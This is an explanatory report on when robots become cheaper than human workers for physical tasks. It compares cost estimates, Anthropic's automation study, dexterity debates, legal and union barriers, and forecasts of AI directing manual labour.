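Published estimates of a humanoid robot's hourly cost range from $2 to more than $35. According to Minevich, Roland Berger estimates $2, JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12, and reports on early industrial deployments give more than $35. If replacing one worker took two humanoids, JPMorgan's estimate would rise to between $20 and $24.

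The $2-an-hour figure is a forecast. Roland Berger's study links it to advanced humanoids that would sell for $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035, and its press release, *Labor for 2 dollars per hour* (2026), describes it as a running cost that robots could reach. The study doesn't break down the $2 or state its assumptions about speed, working hours or supervision. Minevich interprets the figure as covering energy, software, network access and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself.

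On that reading, the table uses the formula to add the missing costs one at a time for a $25,000 robot that lasts five years, at 8% interest. It assumes installation costs $25,000, the same as Agility's deployment fee for a rented robot.

| Costs included | 5,000 hours a year | 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs only | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Plus the robot | $3.25 | $5.13 |
| Plus installation | $4.50 | $8.26 |
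| Plus one attendant for about ten robots | $7.50 | $11.26 |
| If one worker's output takes two robots | $15.01 | $22.52 |

A claim of $2 to $5 an hour can therefore be correct for a cheap robot that runs long hours, needs almost no help and works as fast as a person, but customers can't yet buy such a robot for most physical work. Even the cost in the table's bottom row is below the $24 to $28 an hour that an American warehouse worker costs today, so Roland Berger's robot could be worth buying at several times the advertised hourly cost if it did the work well enough.

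Agility's production targets give a similar range. According to Sankar, a Digit costs about $150,000 to build at launch, and Agility aims to cut this to $30,000 once it makes 10,000 a year. Delivery and five years of servicing cost the company another $90,000. If Agility met the target and sold its robots at cost, a Digit working 120 hours a week would cost under $4 per running hour, and one working a single shift about $12, before energy and supervision.

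## For how many tasks are robots cheaper than people, and how soon could that change?

Robots are cheaper than people for work that fills about 0.3% of American working hours, by Anthropic's estimate. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The wait will probably be shorter, because the projection assumes constant wages and relies on a price trend from older robots. Reasonable changes to those two assumptions shorten it to roughly 10 to 30 years. It could still take 40 years or more if installing and supervising robots doesn't get cheaper along with the machines.

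### How the study graded tasks

In the Anthropic study, Legate-Yang and Massenkoff covered about 900 occupations. They graded physical tasks by where today's robots can do them, from E0 (nowhere) to E3 (even in changing conditions such as a city street). To turn the grades into shares of working hours, they accounted for how long each task takes and how many people do it.

Sartor and colleagues note that the study counts a task if developers have already demonstrated a robot doing it. Earlier research on exposure to robots used patents or counts of installed machines, which mostly reflect the factory robots of past decades.

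The first three rows below come from 최's report on the study. The split by setting uses a figure from investor Chamath Palihapitiya's analysis *Physical AI*, which is separate from the survey of the same name. He reports that about two-thirds of the exposed hours are in spaces built for robots.

| Type of work | Share of US working hours |
|---|---|
| All physical work | 46% |
| Physical work that robots can do in some setting | 34% |
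| Physical work that robots cannot do anywhere | 12% |
| Exposed work that robots can do only in spaces built for them | About 23% |
| Exposed work that robots can do in less controlled places | About 11% |

For most of the exposed hours, a firm would need to have rebuilt the workplace around the robot. The 11% is a better guide to what robots could do in workplaces as they are now.

Robots and large language models can do mostly different work. Between them they can do about 80% of job tasks by working time, according to Anthropic. The rest is highly interpersonal or takes physical skills that robots lack. If language models can do none of the physical work that robots can't, that work makes up more than half of the remaining 20% or so.

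Workers in the exposed jobs are more likely to be men and tend to have less education and lower pay. Low pay makes it harder for robots to cost less than workers.

None of these figures was measured directly in a workplace. 中村 (2026) explains in the Japanese news article *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* that the researchers used Anthropic's AI model Claude to analyse jobs and assess working time, robot abilities and costs. In some cases, they inferred from examples of similar work that a robot could do a task.

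### From ability to cost

Svanberg and colleagues (2024) had already made this kind of comparison for computer vision, which is software that interprets images. According to Sartor and colleagues, that study found that automation would be worthwhile at current costs for only a minority of the tasks the software could do.

Suppose a camera system that inspects parts costs $30,000 a year. Each worker costs $50,000 a year and spends a tenth of the time on inspection, so the system saves $5,000 a year per worker. A plant with three workers would lose $15,000 a year on the system and a plant with thirty would gain $120,000, even though the task is equally exposed to automation in both.

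Robots face this problem in a more severe form, because each new site needs another machine as well as a copy of the software.

According to 中村, the Anthropic study compared the yearly cost of a robot with that of a person doing the same amount of work. It counted the same expenses as the formula for a human-equivalent hour.

The 0.3% result means robots are cheaper than people for fewer than one in a hundred of the hours they could technically work. In a workforce of about 160 million people, 0.3% equals the working time of roughly half a million.

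### Packing and welding

Packing is one of the few jobs in which robots can already compete on cost. 최 reports that robots can do 97% of the tasks in packing and handling packaging. If those tasks take 97% of the time, the rest take about 15 minutes of an eight-hour shift, which another worker could cover. The firm then saves almost a full wage for each packer it replaces.

Automating a whole welding job would cost about five times as much as employing a person because, as 中村 explains, the work around the weld needs separate equipment. A firm that automates only the weld still has to employ someone for the rest, and that person may spend part of the day waiting for the robot.

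The two cases suggest that whether a robot is cheaper than a person depends heavily on how much of the job it can do. A robot that does half of a packer's tasks saves at most half the packer's wage, and often less, because a firm can't easily hire someone for only the remaining half of the work.

### What cheaper robots would change

The study also tested lower prices. If robots were 20% cheaper, they could compete for 0.8% of working hours, according to 최. For them to compete for 10%, costs would have to fall by about 70%, according to Palihapitiya. If the cuts apply to the full cost of robot work, a 20% cut makes a robot competitive wherever it now costs up to 1.25 times as much as a person.

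| Fall in cost | Highest robot cost today that would reach parity, relative to a person | Share of US working hours | Equivalent number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.3% | 0.5 million |
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.8% | 1.3 million |
| 70% | 3.3 | 10% | 16 million |

Few tasks today are close to the point where robots become cheaper than people. If robot prices fell 3% a year, a 20% drop would take about seven years and add only half a percentage point to the share of work for which robots are cheaper. Later price cuts would affect far more work, but even after a 70% drop, people would still be cheaper for about 24 of the 34 percentage points of exposed work.

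The table also shows how much errors in the cost estimates could matter. If the study overestimated every robot's cost by a quarter, the true share today would be 0.8% instead of 0.3%. It would have to have overestimated costs by a factor of more than three for the share to be 10%. A small error could therefore change the exact figure of 0.3%, but only a large one would change the finding that robots are cheaper for very little of today's work.

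### The past 50 years

Anthropic estimates that about 2% of the physical work still beyond robots has come within their reach each year. The yearly gain shrinks as less of that work remains. Robots currently can't do 26% of physical work. At the same pace, that share would fall to 21% in ten years and 13% in 34 years.

If the trend had held at a constant pace for 50 years, robots in the mid-1970s could already have done about 29% of today's physical work, which would be surprising because they had very little ability to see or adapt. The pace may have varied, or the measure may give a lot of credit to machines that worked only in carefully arranged spaces. Either way, the trend is a poor guide to how fast robots are learning to work in ordinary homes and workshops. Playground's benchmarks, for example, showed faster progress in the three months to November 2026 than in the whole year before.

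Over the same 50 years, wages and employment declined more in jobs more exposed to robots. This fits the view that automation hurt those workers, but doesn't establish that robots were responsible. Factory workers also faced import competition and weaker unions, and simpler machines replaced some of them.

Despite the record of past automation, the study finds robots cheaper for only 0.3% of work, probably partly because it starts from tasks people still do. Where robots became much cheaper than people, as in welding car bodies, firms have mostly switched to them, and those hours no longer appear in human jobs. The 0.3% is closer to a backlog of work that firms could save money by automating now than a measure of how much robots have already taken over. It could stay small during rapid automation if firms cleared the backlog quickly.

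### How long a cost gap takes to close

The time a robot needs to match a worker's cost depends on the present gap, the rate at which robot costs fall and the rate at which wages rise:

years to parity = ln(robot cost ÷ human cost) ÷ [ln(1 + wage growth) − ln(1 − yearly fall in robot cost)]

Here, ln is the natural logarithm. In the welding case, the robots cost five times as much as a person. If their cost falls 3% in a year and wages don't change, the ratio drops from 5 to 4.85. If wages also rise 3%, it drops to 4.71. The table shows how many years the ratio takes to reach 1.

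| Yearly change | Robot costs twice as much | Robot costs five times as much | Robot costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cost falls 3%, wages flat | 23 | 53 | 76 |
| Robot cost falls 3%, wages rise 3% | 12 | 27 | 38 |
| Robot cost falls 10%, wages flat | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Robot cost falls 15%, wages flat | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Robot cost falls 30%, wages flat | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

The size of the cost gap between robots and people has a greater effect on when robots reach parity if robot costs fall slowly. If they fall 3% a year, a robot that costs ten times as much as a person for the same task takes 23 years longer to reach parity than one that costs five times as much. If they fall 30% a year, it takes only two years longer.

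A decline of 30% a year would be hard to sustain. Unitree's costs suggest that each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by about 15%. At that rate, manufacturers' cumulative output would have to grow about 4.6-fold every year. For a 15% yearly decline, it would only have to double each year, which is much easier while the industry is small.

### Does the old price trend fit new robots?

The study's slow decline of about 3% a year comes from the history of robot prices. Over 40 years it adds up to 70%, which is how far costs must fall to reach 10% of working hours. The projection therefore seems to apply the trend in robot prices to the whole cost of robot work.

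This could make the projection too optimistic. Suppose the robot accounts for 30% of the total cost, and other costs, such as installation and supervision, stay the same. A 70% fall in the robot's price would then reduce the total by only 21%. After 40 years, robots would be competitive for only slightly more than 0.8% of working hours.

The 3% rate could also be too slow. Adjusted for quality, industrial robot prices fell by about 10% a year between 1990 and 2005. At that rate, a 70% fall would take 11 years, at least for firms that can use the extra quality.

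Prices are also unlikely to fall at the same rate for every kind of robot. *Robots and Employment*, which uses Japanese records of robot shipments from 1978 to 2017, found that price trends differed between applications such as welding and assembly. Costs have fallen especially fast for humanoids. Unitree's average cost of making one fell by 23% in 2025, and RethinkX's *When will the disruption of labor occur* cites a Goldman Sachs figure of around a 40% drop in humanoid manufacturing costs in a single year. Declines that steep are common when a product is new, and they may not last.

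Cheap humanoids would affect only part of the estimate. Most of the exposed hours are in spaces built for robots, where Palihapitiya says machines made for one job fit best. A humanoid's price doesn't matter for a task if a fixed arm is cheaper or if the humanoid can't do the work. The slower trend may therefore be about right for factory cells but too slow for the 11% of hours in less controlled places.

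### If wages rise

According to 中村, the projection holds both wages and the content of jobs fixed. If wages rose 3% a year while robot costs fell 3%, robots would reach 10% of working hours in about 20 years instead of 40.

If the 3% fall in robot costs is already adjusted for inflation, the wage figure should be too. A 3% pay rise in a year with 2% inflation is a real rise of only about 1%. If real wages grow 1% a year, robots would take about 30 years to reach 10%.

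Higher wages would also make robots more expensive, since people install, supervise and repair them. Suppose a robot costs five times as much as a worker, and a third of that is the pay of the people who look after it. Their pay alone is about 1.7 times the cost of the worker. If their pay rises at the same rate as the worker's, the robot can't become as cheap as the worker without needing less human help, even if the hardware becomes free.

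Assuming that jobs stay the same has a less certain effect. Redesigning work to suit machines would bring automation forward, for instance by changing a product so that it needs fewer welds, but new tasks could give people more to do.

### One robot or several?

These estimates depend heavily on whether each task needs its own machine. Suppose a job has five tasks that each take a fifth of the day. The worker costs $50,000 a year, and so does a machine that can do only one of the tasks, at a person's speed. Automating the whole job takes five machines, each idle for four-fifths of the day, and costs $250,000 a year, five times as much as the worker.

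A single robot that could do all five tasks for $50,000 a year would cost the same as the worker, closing the fivefold gap without any fall in price. The published welding case seems closer to the first arrangement, because it uses separate equipment for the surrounding work. If the study treated many other jobs the same way, its timeline would be too long for a world with capable general-purpose robots.

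Such robots do not exist yet for most of this work. Rivière and Denain consider weak transfer of skills between tasks to be the main bottleneck, and a robot that has to be trained separately for every task loses much of its advantage. A general-purpose robot may also be slower at each task than a machine built for it. If the robot in the example worked at 40% of human speed, it would cost two and a half times as much as the worker, but still half as much as the five machines.

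A large firm can also spread the cost of machines over more work. If a plant employed five people in this job, five specialised machines could do all their work and stay busy all day. The five machines would cost $250,000 in total, the same as the five workers. The same equipment would cost five times as much as the worker it replaced in a workshop with only one, which may partly explain why small factories have so few robots.

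Travis Kalanick, whose industrial AI company Atoms raised $1.7 billion in 2026, makes a similar distinction. According to Palihapitiya, Kalanick sees humanoids as suited to "low-scale tasks in human environments" and specialised machines as better for industry. On that view, general-purpose robots matter most where no single task would keep a machine busy all day, as in a small workshop or a home.

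### Faster robots that need less help

Costs can also fall without any change in prices. Palihapitiya points out that Anthropic measures the cost of each unit of work, so a robot becomes cheaper if it works faster or needs less supervision. The robot in the previous section's example worked at 40% of human speed and cost $23 for an hour's worth of human work. If its speed doubled and it needed no supervision, that cost would fall to about $8 with no saving on the hardware. This two-thirds drop is close to the 70% in Anthropic's projection.

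Better software might deliver much of this within a few years for some tasks. 星动纪元's logistics robot became 12 times faster at one job in six months. Removing supervision is harder, because rare failures take the longest to eliminate and a robot that works alone has to handle nearly all of them. A firm would also need robots that stay fast and reliable as the work changes.

Anthropic's fastest scenario allows for costs to fall up to four times as fast as in the past. Palihapitiya reports that robots would then reach 10% of working hours around 2040. A 70% fall over 14 years averages about 8% a year, which is modest for a fast scenario because the quality-adjusted cost of industrial robots fell faster than that between 1990 and 2005. If general-purpose robots become reliable in ordinary workplaces, robots could reach 10% well before 2040.

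### From lower costs to actual use

The projections estimate when robots would become cheaper than people, but firms may take years longer to use them. Adoption seems to lag even for software, which firms can use without installing machinery. Sartor and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of language models. Mertens and colleagues found that models could complete about half of the tasks accessible to them at least as well as an average person. Yu and colleagues found that only 11% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had deeply integrated AI.

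## Which physical tasks would stay human longest?

The tasks likely to stay human longest include making repairs by touch and out of sight, routing limp materials such as wiring, and maintaining old equipment. Robots may still struggle with these after they can drive, pack and build. People may also keep doing nursing and personal care, partly because the work is physically difficult and partly because patients want a person or the law requires one.

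### What heavy industry needs people for

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that robots will proliferate once AI can do the cognitive work that people do. He has also analysed which industrial work would still need a body at that point. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work a remote worker can do.

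Binder imagines an economy that exists only to build more factories, robots and computer chips, and uses US industry data to estimate which workers it would need. Heavy-industry trades dominate the estimate, while waiters, doctors and babysitters hardly appear, because this economy provides almost nothing for consumers. He then uses O*NET to split the jobs into activities, and weights each activity by the number of people who do it.

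| What the work requires | Share of labour | What could replace the person |
|---|---|---|
| No body, or the economy doesn't need the task | About 53% | Software |
| Operating a machine, such as a car or crane | 6% | Sensors on the machine and an AI that controls it |
| Perception, such as reading a gauge or inspecting a part | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a drone that carries them |
| Movement and manual skill | 33% | Robots |

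Most of the work that doesn't require a body is routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. Autonomous machines, such as self-driving cars and mining trucks, already compete with human operators. Binder notes that people need at most several thousand hours to master even the hardest controls, so he expects an AI with similar intellectual abilities to learn them too.

Half of the manual work takes place in factories. Another 32% is field work, done outdoors in uncontrolled settings, and 18% is maintenance and repair. As shares of all labour in Binder's economy, these are about 17%, 11% and 6%. These shares aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's estimate that 46% of American working hours are physical, because Binder leaves out most cooking, cleaning and caring.

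He considers factory work the easiest manual work to automate, since a firm can design the building, the machines and the flow of parts together. Specialised machines already do the skilled part of many jobs that seem to need hands. For example, an automatic screwdriving station can detect a crossed thread from the twisting force, and ultrasonic welders can splice wires. A person often still feeds in the parts, but this takes less skill than the original job.

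Wiring is the main exception. People still hand-assemble most wire harnesses, the bundles of cables that run through cars and other machines. Machines can cut, strip, crimp, splice and tape the wires, but none can route a harness from end to end. The cables have no fixed shape, the designs vary a lot, and cheap labour has made it hard for machines to compete. CATL's humanoids can plug in flexible battery cables, but laying a dozen cables along the right paths means controlling their whole length as well as their ends.

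Binder is also optimistic about automating the construction of factories, mines and power plants, where machines already do much of the digging, pouring and lifting. People still join buried pipes, tie steel reinforcement and bolt hanging beams into place. He argues that this work is coarse and heavy enough for robots to manage. But nobody sells a general construction robot that can do it, and Binder did not assess the tasks one by one. His argument here relies mostly on his judgement that ordinary engineering will be enough.

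### Repairs that people do by feel

Repair is a small part of Binder's breakdown, but it includes many of the tasks he is least sure robots could do. Faults are unpredictable, and the repairer has to work around whatever is already there. AGI could probably work out what is wrong, but getting a robot to the fault and fixing it is harder.

Some of the physical difficulties have fairly simple solutions. A person braced against something firm can push about three times as hard as one standing free, and a robot could also brace itself by clamping onto a wall or a heavy base. Handling stiff cables is harder because the robot has to predict how they will bend.

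Binder thinks automation may take longest in work that people do by feel because they can't see the part they're handling, such as plugging in a connector behind a flange or undoing a bolt inside a cabinet. Today's grippers have almost no sense of touch. If firms had to automate all industrial work now, with AGI but no further progress in robots, Binder guesses that they would fail to automate a few percent of it and could automate a larger share only awkwardly.

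### Brooks on touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks is much more sceptical about robot hands. He has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids.

Brooks points out that the most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. One German company sells more than 1,000 versions. Researchers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says none has been strong and durable enough for industrial use.

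Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Different kinds respond to different things, such as gentle pressure, stretching skin, or the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Roland Berger estimates that a robot hand needs more than 100 sensors to match human touch. That looks low by comparison, though a robot may not need to copy every receptor.

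He illustrates the point with two videos from a laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, even though she can see the matches and still has feeling in the rest of her hand.

She lit the match without feeling in her fingertips, but it took her four times as long. That difference in speed can decide whether a person or a robot gets the work. At a quarter of human speed, the robot in the earlier cost example would cost $37 to do what an American maintenance worker does in an hour for about $33.

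Brooks also doubts that companies are collecting the right data. AI systems learned to recognise speech from huge datasets, but engineers first put the sound into a useful form, for instance by splitting it into frequency bands, and could draw on methods developed for the telephone network. No comparable technology exists for recording touch and playing it back. Brooks criticises Figure and Tesla for relying on video of people at work, because it shows where a worker's hands go but not what the worker feels.

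Figure's later home trials are partly evidence against him, because pretraining on recordings of people made its robot far more successful at chores. But the chores involved toys, bedding and towels, which the robot could see and didn't need to grip precisely. The trials did not test whether it could find a loose screw by feel.

Brooks predicted that it would take more than ten years for humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be used profitably. His argument doesn't establish such a long delay, because touch sensors and ways of recording touch could improve much sooner. For example, he describes an MIT device that lets a person control a robot hand by moving their own fingers while the robot's touch sensors record each contact.

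### Can firms avoid the need for touch?

Binder agrees that no robot hand matches a human one, but argues that most tasks don't require a hand that good. People who have lost an arm can farm, weld and work in construction with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and provides almost no sense of touch. People with numbed fingertips can hold a full glass without spilling it.

In replies to readers, Brooks accepted that a woman born without a sense of touch had built an independent life, but said her dexterity was far below what factory work or nursing requires. His example was reaching into a bag's inner pocket, recognising several objects by touch, and pulling out the right one. He also wrote that people without arms can't do factory jobs unless someone restructures the work.

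Brooks and Binder therefore disagree largely about restructuring jobs. Brooks is arguing against humanoid companies' promise that their robots can take over a job without changing it. Binder expects firms to change the job. For example, they can attach a drill or welding torch directly to a machine's arm so that it never has to grip one.

Brooks's account of parcel handling offers some evidence for Binder's side. Many warehouse robots pick up goods with suction cups. Brooks notes that soft packaging and suction grippers have developed together, so suction is now the fastest and easiest way for a robot to grab many parcels.

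Firms can also replace whole modules instead of repairing them in place. A robot pulls out the failed unit and slides in a new one, and the difficult repair happens later on an open bench. Airlines and data centres already work this way. New equipment could make the swap easier, with pins that guide each module in and connectors designed for machines. Manufacturers can build entire electrical rooms in a factory, test them there, and ship them to the site in one piece.

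But replacing whole modules can be expensive. Suppose a worker who costs $33 an hour takes two hours to replace a $20 part deep inside a machine. That repair costs $86. Swapping the whole module takes ten minutes, or about $6 of labour, but the replacement costs $300. The swap saves money only if the firm can restore the old module for less than about $80 and use it again.

Redesigning new equipment also doesn't change what is already installed. If owners replace 3% of their equipment each year, 54% of today's stock will still be in use after 20 years. If they replace only 1%, which may be closer to the rate for wiring and pipes in houses, 82% will remain. Binder expects owners to scrap some old equipment early, but thinks it may stay cheaper to employ people to maintain the rest.

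Human repair work is likely to last longer in old houses than in new factories. A plumber in an old house may have to work behind a wall on pipes that several previous owners have altered. No manufacturer can redesign those pipes, and a robot company can't train its model on that exact layout.

### Why an exposure index puts construction first

An index from Sartor and colleagues seems to point the other way. It gives construction the highest exposure to robots of 22 job families, followed by farming and transport, with repair not far behind. The table shows some of their scores, in standard deviations from the average occupation. The last column comes from an earlier index of exposure to language models.

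| Job family | Exposure to robots | Exposure to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 1.07 | −0.96 |
| Transport and material moving | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Installation and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Buildings and grounds maintenance | 0.69 | −1.12 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.06 | 0.12 |
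| Healthcare support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Personal care and service | −0.06 | −0.34 |

To build the index, Sartor and colleagues drew up a list of 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and route planning, from 78 research, industry and standards documents. A language model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 abilities that O*NET uses to describe jobs, such as manual dexterity. Adding up an ability's 16 ratings gives its overall relatedness to robotics. An occupation's raw score is a weighted average:

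exposure = sum of (relatedness × importance × level) ÷ sum of (importance × level)

Importance is how much a job depends on an ability, and level is how much of that ability the job requires. Pile-driver operators ranked first among 774 occupations. The top 20 also included truck drivers, tree trimmers and people who sew by hand.

A high score means a job relies on abilities roboticists are trying to give machines, whether or not robots have them yet. Sartor and colleagues call the index an upper bound because it leaves out current performance, cost, regulation and safety. They also advise using it only to rank occupations, since language models can put items in the right order but get the overall level wrong.

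The difference is clearest in repair. Repair workers grip, reach and use tools all day, so their jobs would change greatly if robots mastered those skills. But Anthropic measured what robots can do now, which includes very little general repair. Schaal's index rates how hard tasks are for AI in principle, and it puts maintenance, farming and construction at the bottom. The same difficult manual work can therefore score high in one index and low in another.

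The robot index also seems to suggest that touch hardly matters. When Sartor and colleagues removed touch sensing from the list of 16 capabilities, occupations moved an average of only 0.4 percentile points, the smallest change for any capability. Removing physical collaboration with people had the largest effect, at 2.5 points.

But the index adds capabilities together, so a job keeps most of its score when one is missing. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that it can't represent a task that needs several capabilities at once. Suppose a robot has 90% of the vision, 90% of the grip and 10% of the touch that a repair requires. Its average is 63%, but it may still be unable to finish the repair.

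### Nursing and personal care

Care jobs are near the middle of the robot ranking because they combine lifting and washing with conversation and judgement. Anthropic found that current robots can do little of a nurse's work, even in highly controlled surroundings.

Carers help people stand, wash, use the toilet and get in and out of bed. The person may be frightened or in pain, and may suddenly lose their balance. A single fall can break an elderly patient's hip, so a robot doing this work would need to be more reliable than a packing robot, which can drop one box in a thousand without much harm.

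A machine can help with one of these tasks without saving time. In *Robots Won't Save Japan*, the anthropologist James Wright describes a Japanese care home that tried a lifting robot called Hug. Staff soon stopped using it because wheeling it from room to room took too long. A lighter or self-driving machine might do better, but it would still have to work in small bedrooms and bathrooms.

*Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites US government projections that demand for home care aides, electricians and cooks will grow through 2035. Nordqvist adds that these jobs are less exposed to AI but not immune, because software can take over their planning and paperwork long before robots can do the physical part. Growing demand also doesn't show that the work will stay human, since a shortage of carers would give care homes a stronger reason to buy robots.

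### Preferences, laws and contracts

People may keep some tasks even after robots can do them well and cheaply.

Many customers prefer a person. In an international survey by Hexagon, an industrial technology company that makes robots, respondents wanted robots in warehouses and factories but not in hospitals or schools (Prolific North, *Keep robots out of schools and hospitals*, 2026). Hexagon would benefit from more enthusiasm for robots, which makes this reluctance more believable. Hale's *People are warming up to robots at work* (2026) reports that public support for robots was growing, but that most people did not want a robot to care for them.

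People who say in a survey that they prefer a human carer may not pay extra for one. Suppose a home care aide costs $23 an hour and a robot costs $10 for the same work. For someone who needs four hours of help a day, choosing the person would cost an extra $19,000 a year. Some families would pay this, but insurers and public health systems might not. Some people might also prefer a robot to a stranger for help with washing, or prefer a robot to no help at all.

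Licensing rules can require a human worker even when a machine could do the work. Since 2004, California has set minimum numbers of licensed nurses for hospitals, including at least one for every two patients in intensive care. A hospital can use robots to fetch supplies, but it can't count them as nurses. The rule protects the number of nurses more than any particular task, so robots could take over some of the lifting without reducing how many nurses a hospital must have. Many US states also license electricians, but a state could let one licensed electrician supervise several robots.

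Liability matters most where a mistake can injure someone. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reportedly paid her at least $8 million.

Three weeks after the accident, California's regulators suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and it had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. A human driver's mistake rarely takes other drivers off the road, but one accident can ground a whole fleet that runs the same software. Waymo continued to expand, however, so the risk of a fleet-wide shutdown can destroy one company without ensuring that people keep doing the driving.

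Humanoids also have to meet safety standards before they can work among people. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized walking robot. Such robots use powerful motors to keep their balance, and their legs can swing hard if they fall. Larger robots are much more dangerous, because doubling a robot's height, with the same proportions, makes it about eight times as heavy, and Brooks estimates that it needs at least eight times as much energy. He doesn't expect anyone to certify walking humanoids to share spaces with people until someone develops a safer design.

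For now, companies deal with this by keeping humanoids apart from people. In a comment on Brooks's article, someone who appeared to work on Digit, Agility's humanoid, wrote that keeping the robot in a separate work area is normal practice in robotics. The commenter gave 24 months, or some time in 2027, as a conservative estimate for a version that could safely leave that area in an industrial setting. Brooks was unconvinced, and recalled standing far too close to a Digit when it fell over a few years earlier. Separation can work in a warehouse, but a robot that has to stay 3 metres away from people can't help someone out of bed.

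Union contracts can keep people in work that machines already do elsewhere. The contract between the International Longshoremen's Association and port employers on the US East and Gulf coasts bars fully automated terminals until September 2030. Employers can still introduce equipment that people help to operate, subject to job protections. Rotterdam has had automated container terminals since the 1990s, and some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, where dockworkers have a different union, are also automated. The International Longshoremen's Association will have to negotiate again to keep the ban after 2030.

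### Eight occupations compared

The table rates today's American jobs. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far, and each covers the whole job rather than its easiest task. The cost gap is how much more a robot would cost than a person. The gaps for packers and welders come from the Anthropic study, as 최 reports, and the others are rougher estimates.

Warehouse packers have no strong barrier in any column, so they are likely to be among the first to lose most of their tasks. For truck drivers, safety approval and liability are bigger barriers than the physical work, and one state could remove them years before another. An electrician's job will probably split, with robots doing more of the work in new buildings while people continue to rewire old ones. Home care aides, who are among the lowest paid of the eight, have high barriers in every column, so their work could stay human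 for a long time without becoming well paid.

| Occupation | Site variability | Need for touch | Cost of error | Cost gap | Legal or personal barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse packer | Low | Low | Low | Small or none | Low |
| Office cleaner | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Truck driver | Medium | Low | Very high | Medium | High (safety approval, liability) |
| Welder | Medium | Medium | High | Robot costs about five times as much | Low |
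| Restaurant cook | Medium | Medium | Medium | Large | Low |
| Electrician | High | High | High | Robots can't do the job | High (licensing, liability) |
| Hospital nurse | Medium | High | Very high | Robots can't do the job | High (licensing, patients' preferences) |
| Home care aide | High | High | High | Robots can't do the job | High (clients' preferences, safety standards) |

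## How well can AI direct people who do physical work?

AI agents can already hire people, schedule them and tell them what to do, but the few shops they run lose money and rely on staff to catch the agents' mistakes. Simpler software has directed warehouse workers and drivers for years. Its measured effects on output range from a few percent to about 50%, far below the tenfold increase in physical production that, by one estimate, more capable AI might bring.

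### The tenfold estimate

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar give that estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They expect AI to direct human workers before robots can staff whole factories, because directing people only requires AI to get better at thinking and planning. Many people would do physical work in the meantime because their cognitive work would no longer be useful.

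Workers could carry phones or other sensors that let an AI watch them and give advice in real time. The AI could use the same data to improve how a whole factory runs, or to coordinate many people on a complicated project. Forethought argues that firms could in principle adopt this quite quickly, depending on regulation and how readily people adapt, but gives no date.

The table compares the estimate with a more cautious case. The gains multiply, and Forethought rounds its total down from 12.

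| Source of the gain | Forethought's estimate | Cautious case | Assumption in the cautious case |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | 1.2 times | The average worker reaches a level that one in six now exceeds |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | 1.7 times | The bottom of Forethought's range |
| More manual workers | 2 times | 1.3 times | A quarter of non-physical working hours move to physical work |
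| Total | About 10 times | 2.7 times | |

The figure for individual workers relies partly on studies of people doing the same job. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above average produced 1.2 times as much as the average worker. If output follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above average produces 1.6 times as much. A similar study implies 1.9 times. About one worker in 740 is that far above average, so to double output, AI would have to make the average worker slightly better than the best of 740.

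David Manheim, a researcher who studies risks from AI, objected that assuming performance is normally distributed rules out a few workers being many times better than average. Studies of manual work usually count direct output, such as the number of dishes a cook prepares, which varies little. He argued that workers could differ much more in quality, consistency or profit. Benjamin Todd, who has reviewed research on how much people differ in productivity, replied that the studies he had seen found clearly skewed output only in fairly elite knowledge work. Manheim said he had no evidence of such skew among manual workers, but doubted that the usual data would capture it.

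One study cited in Forethought's own footnotes gives Manheim some support. Measured in dollars, workers one standard deviation above the median were twice as productive as the median worker, and those three standard deviations above were 25 times as productive. But a wide spread in productivity raises the potential gain from AI only if AI can pass on what makes the best workers better. It could remind a roofer to fit a seal that prevents thousands of dollars of damage, but it couldn't pass on a plasterer's 20 years of practice with a trowel.

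Better organisation contributes most to the estimate. Forethought cites three papers suggesting that a firm two standard deviations above average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. But firms also differ in their machines and products, and the best ones may employ better workers, so the estimate could count some of the same gain twice. Forethought partly allows for this by using two standard deviations instead of three, since AI can't quickly replace a firm's equipment.

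A direct experiment found a much smaller effect. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports that productivity rose by 17% in the first year at randomly chosen Indian textile factories that received free management consulting. The consultants introduced fairly ordinary practices, such as regular maintenance and stock records, so a capable AI might achieve more. If better organisation added only 17%, though, the total in the cautious case would fall from 2.7 to 1.8 times.

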